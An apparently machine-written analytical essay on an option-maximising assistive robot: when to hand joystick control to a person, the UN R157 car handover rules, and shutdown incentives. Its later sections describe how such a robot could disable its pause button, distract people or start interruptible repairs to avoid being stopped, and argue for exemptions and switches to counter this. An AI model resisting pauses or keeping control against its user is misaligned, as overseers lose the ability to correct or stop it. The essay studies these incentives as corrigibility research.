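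An assistant should not treat silence as consent to lower the floor. Zhang and colleagues' robot treats an unknown feature as locked until it has an answer. Similarly, if the person doesn't reply, the floor should stay at 4 bits and the robot should keep escorting. But if someone who normally answers stops answering, they may be ill, and the robot should call for help.

### When does direct control give the person more options?

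Suppose the robot can give the person joystick control while the lift is broken. A person who can operate it has 3.5 bits, compared with 3 under ESCORT, because they no longer have to explain where they want to go. A person who can't has only 0.5 bits. If q is the probability that the person is able, handover gives 0.5 + 3q bits on average, which is more than ESCORT gives only if q exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. The threshold is so high because the 2.5 bits an unable person loses are five times what an able person gains.

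A plain average may still be too favourable to handover. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score gives bad outcomes extra weight by averaging 2^(−bits) when its parameters all equal 1. Under that score, handover is better only if q exceeds 94%. The threshold also depends on what the robot would otherwise do. If the alternative is CLEAR, which gives 2 bits, a plain average favours handover once q exceeds 50%.

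The robot can test the person's ability before it decides. Suppose a short steering test gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not the person is able. If q was 50% beforehand, a pass raises it to 90%, which is enough. If q was 30%, a pass raises it to only 79%, so the robot should keep escorting unless the person also passes a second, independent test. That second pass would raise q to 97%.

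Whether to hand over control also depends on why the option score is low. A broken lift is no evidence of how well someone can steer, but an illness that lowered the score by making their choices less reliable probably affects their steering too. Handover is therefore likely to be least useful when the person's own incapacity put them below the floor. Suppose 95% of people are able to steer when a broken lift is the cause and 30% when an illness is. A robot that knows only that the floor is out of reach, and considers both causes equally likely, should put q at about 63% and keep control.

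Besides ability, the person needs to know the current situation, for example that the robot has cut the power for a repair. They also need enough time to take over before anything urgent happens, and the transfer should not leave them worse off. If the robot stops escorting one round before the person has working controls, they spend that round at 0 bits. At a gain of half a bit per round, even an able person needs six rounds to make up the loss.

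### How an automated car hands over to its driver

Cars that drive themselves on motorways also have to hand control back to a person, and they have only seconds to do it. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane at up to 130 km/h. When the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over, which is called a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the system performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, stopping the car in the safest place it can reach.

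| Situation | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles | Starts a transition demand |
| The last 30 seconds contain fewer than two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement | Warns the driver at once, and starts a transition demand if the warning has gone on for 15 seconds |
| A planned event is coming, such as a motorway exit | Starts the demand early enough to stop the car before the event if the driver never responds |
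| The driver has not responded 4 seconds into the demand | Has to have escalated the demand by then |
| The driver has not responded 10 seconds into the demand | May start the minimum-risk manoeuvre, but not before |
| The car or the system has a severe failure | May start the manoeuvre immediately |

The system keeps driving during the transition, so there is no gap in control. It switches off films or games on the car's own screens and controls the lights, wipers and demisting as needed to help the driver resume. These rules cover all the conditions above, because the system checks that the driver is able to take over, tells them they need to, gives them time and keeps the car safe in the meantime.

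These figures come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The United Nations treaty record lists several later amendments, the most recent from January 2026, so designers should check the consolidated text before copying the figures. One adopted supplement, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises, covers lane changes and the system's status after an engine start, not handover. The regulation sets requirements and doesn't show how often drivers take over successfully.

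The most useful idea for the lift robot is to plan the handover backwards from the event that makes it necessary. If the battery will last three more hours and getting the person home takes one, the robot has to ask within two hours, and start for home by then if nobody answers. It should keep escorting the person until they have actually taken the joystick.

The minimum-risk manoeuvre doesn't transfer so easily to the lift robot. A stationary car with its hazard lights on is usually safer than a moving car without a driver, but a robot that stops in the hallway may leave the person stuck behind it. A safe stop for the lift robot might mean taking the person home, clearing the hallway, parking in a corner and phoning a relative. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot call a human supervisor when its recovery policy fails, which also fits here.

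### Who should decide?

The 5/6 rule lets the robot keep control whenever its own calculation favours doing so. One objection is that the decision belongs to the person, whatever their option score would be. If q is 60%, handover averages 2.3 bits and ESCORT gives 3, so a robot that follows the score refuses to hand over control. But the person might prefer going out alone with fewer choices to being accompanied with more. Heitzig and Potham's score counts a goal equally whether the person or the robot achieves it, so it misses this preference unless the designer lists "doing it alone" as a separate goal. The robot's estimate of q would also determine whether the robot stays in charge, so if the estimate were always too low, the person would never get the chance to prove it wrong.

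The case for measurement is that people who ask for control haven't always thought it through. Someone with a high fever may demand the joystick and regret it an hour later. A heavy robot can also endanger neighbours who use the same stairs. Specific dangers like these are good reasons for an exception, but a difference of 0.7 bits is not a danger, and it seems a weak reason to overrule an adult in their own home.

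It is reasonable to give the person authority to take control whenever they ask, unless that would put someone in immediate danger. If nobody has asked, the robot should offer control only when it expects, based on the calculation, that the person will end up with more options. Similarly, the lane-keeping regulation lets the driver override the system at any time but requires a transfer that the system starts to follow the steps in the table. The car must also guard against accidental presses of the driver's switch and make sure that the driver is steering when the system turns off.

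### Why the robot may resist a pause

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person. Suppose the value is 6 or −4 with equal probability. Acting is then worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the value and stops only the bad action, waiting is worth 3, so the robot has a reason to let the person decide. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 5e, and acting becomes the better option for the robot once e exceeds 40%.

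The robot defers in this game because the person has information that the robot lacks. An option-scoring robot like Heitzig and Potham's doesn't have that reason to defer, because it forms beliefs only about what people could achieve, not about what they want. If someone pauses it because they would like to be alone, the robot takes into account the change in people's options, measured in bits, but not the wish to be alone.

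It may still allow pausing, because a working pause button is itself an option. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the button adds 1 bit, while a pause costs the person d bits of help. The robot expects the person to want it paused in any given round with probability p. From their definition of the score, with the two parameters for inequality aversion multiplying to 1, it follows that the robot prefers a working button to a disabled one if

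γp(2^d − 1) < 1.

Suppose the person has 3 bits while the robot escorts them and 1 bit while it is paused, so d = 2. With γ = 0.9, the robot leaves the button working only if p is below 37%. If someone wants it to stop half the time, the robot disables the button. This is the wrong way round, because the people who most want to pause the robot can't.

The printed proof uses a slightly different formula, which raises the number of bits to a power instead of using it as the exponent. Both formulas happen to give 37% in the lift example. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it. Under the printed formula, the robot keeps the button working for p up to about 1/11. With the score as they define it, the limit is about 1/1,000, so their robot could be much more resistant to pausing than the paper suggests. It is even less willing to let people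 destroy it, because they would then lose its help permanently.

Heitzig and Potham prove only that their robot does best by binding itself to the policy it would have followed anyway. A robot that would refuse a pause would therefore announce its refusal in advance, so these binding commitments don't ensure that it hands control back.

Making the person less dependent on the robot works better. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot plan as if it might break down at any time, so that it avoids becoming indispensable. If the lift robot clears the hallway first and the hallway stays clear, the person has 2 bits during a pause instead of 1. Then d is 1, the condition becomes γp < 1, and the robot leaves the button working no matter how often the person uses it.

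They also raise the possibility of letting the robot learn which goals the person has and give those more weight. A request to stop would then count as evidence about the person's goals, as it does in the off-switch game. But the robot could learn the wrong goals, as the goal-inferring assistant of Du and colleagues did when it put a block on the square where the person wanted to go.

### Taking handover out of the optimisation

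A designer can instead exempt handover from the optimisation, so that the robot stops or yields whenever the person asks, whatever this does to its score. The simplest version is a physical switch that the robot can't disable. Pressing the switch is guaranteed to work, but a robot whose score drops with every pause still has a reason to prevent people from pressing it. It could distract them, or start a repair that would leave the hallway blocked if interrupted.

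The designer can remove that reason by having the robot plan as if nobody will ever ask it to stop, which means setting p to zero in the condition above. The robot then has nothing to gain from avoiding requests. It also has no reason to prepare for them and may leave the hallway cluttered, so it should still plan for ordinary breakdowns. Planning for breakdowns but not for requests is easy to write into a small model but harder to achieve in a robot that learns from experience. If pauses during training tend to lower its score, it may learn to avoid them anyway.

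The exemption should cover only requests from the person. If the robot can also start a handover, the designer has to decide whether it is still penalized for the shortfall afterwards. With a penalty of 5 points per missing bit, the robot loses a net 2 points per round during the breakdown. If the penalty ends at handover, the robot nets 0 afterwards, so it gives the joystick to anyone, able or not. If the penalty continues, the robot loses 2.5 points per round even with an able person at 3.5 bits, so it never offers the joystick. A separate rule, such as the 5/6 threshold, avoids both problems.

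The robot also needs to leave things in a safe state when it stops. If the person interrupts REPAIR halfway through, stopping immediately would leave them at 0 bits with nobody working on the problem. The robot should restore the power and clear a path first, unless the person tells it to stop immediately. This clean-up needs a short time limit, perhaps five minutes, because otherwise the robot could delay stopping for as long as it found more to clean up.
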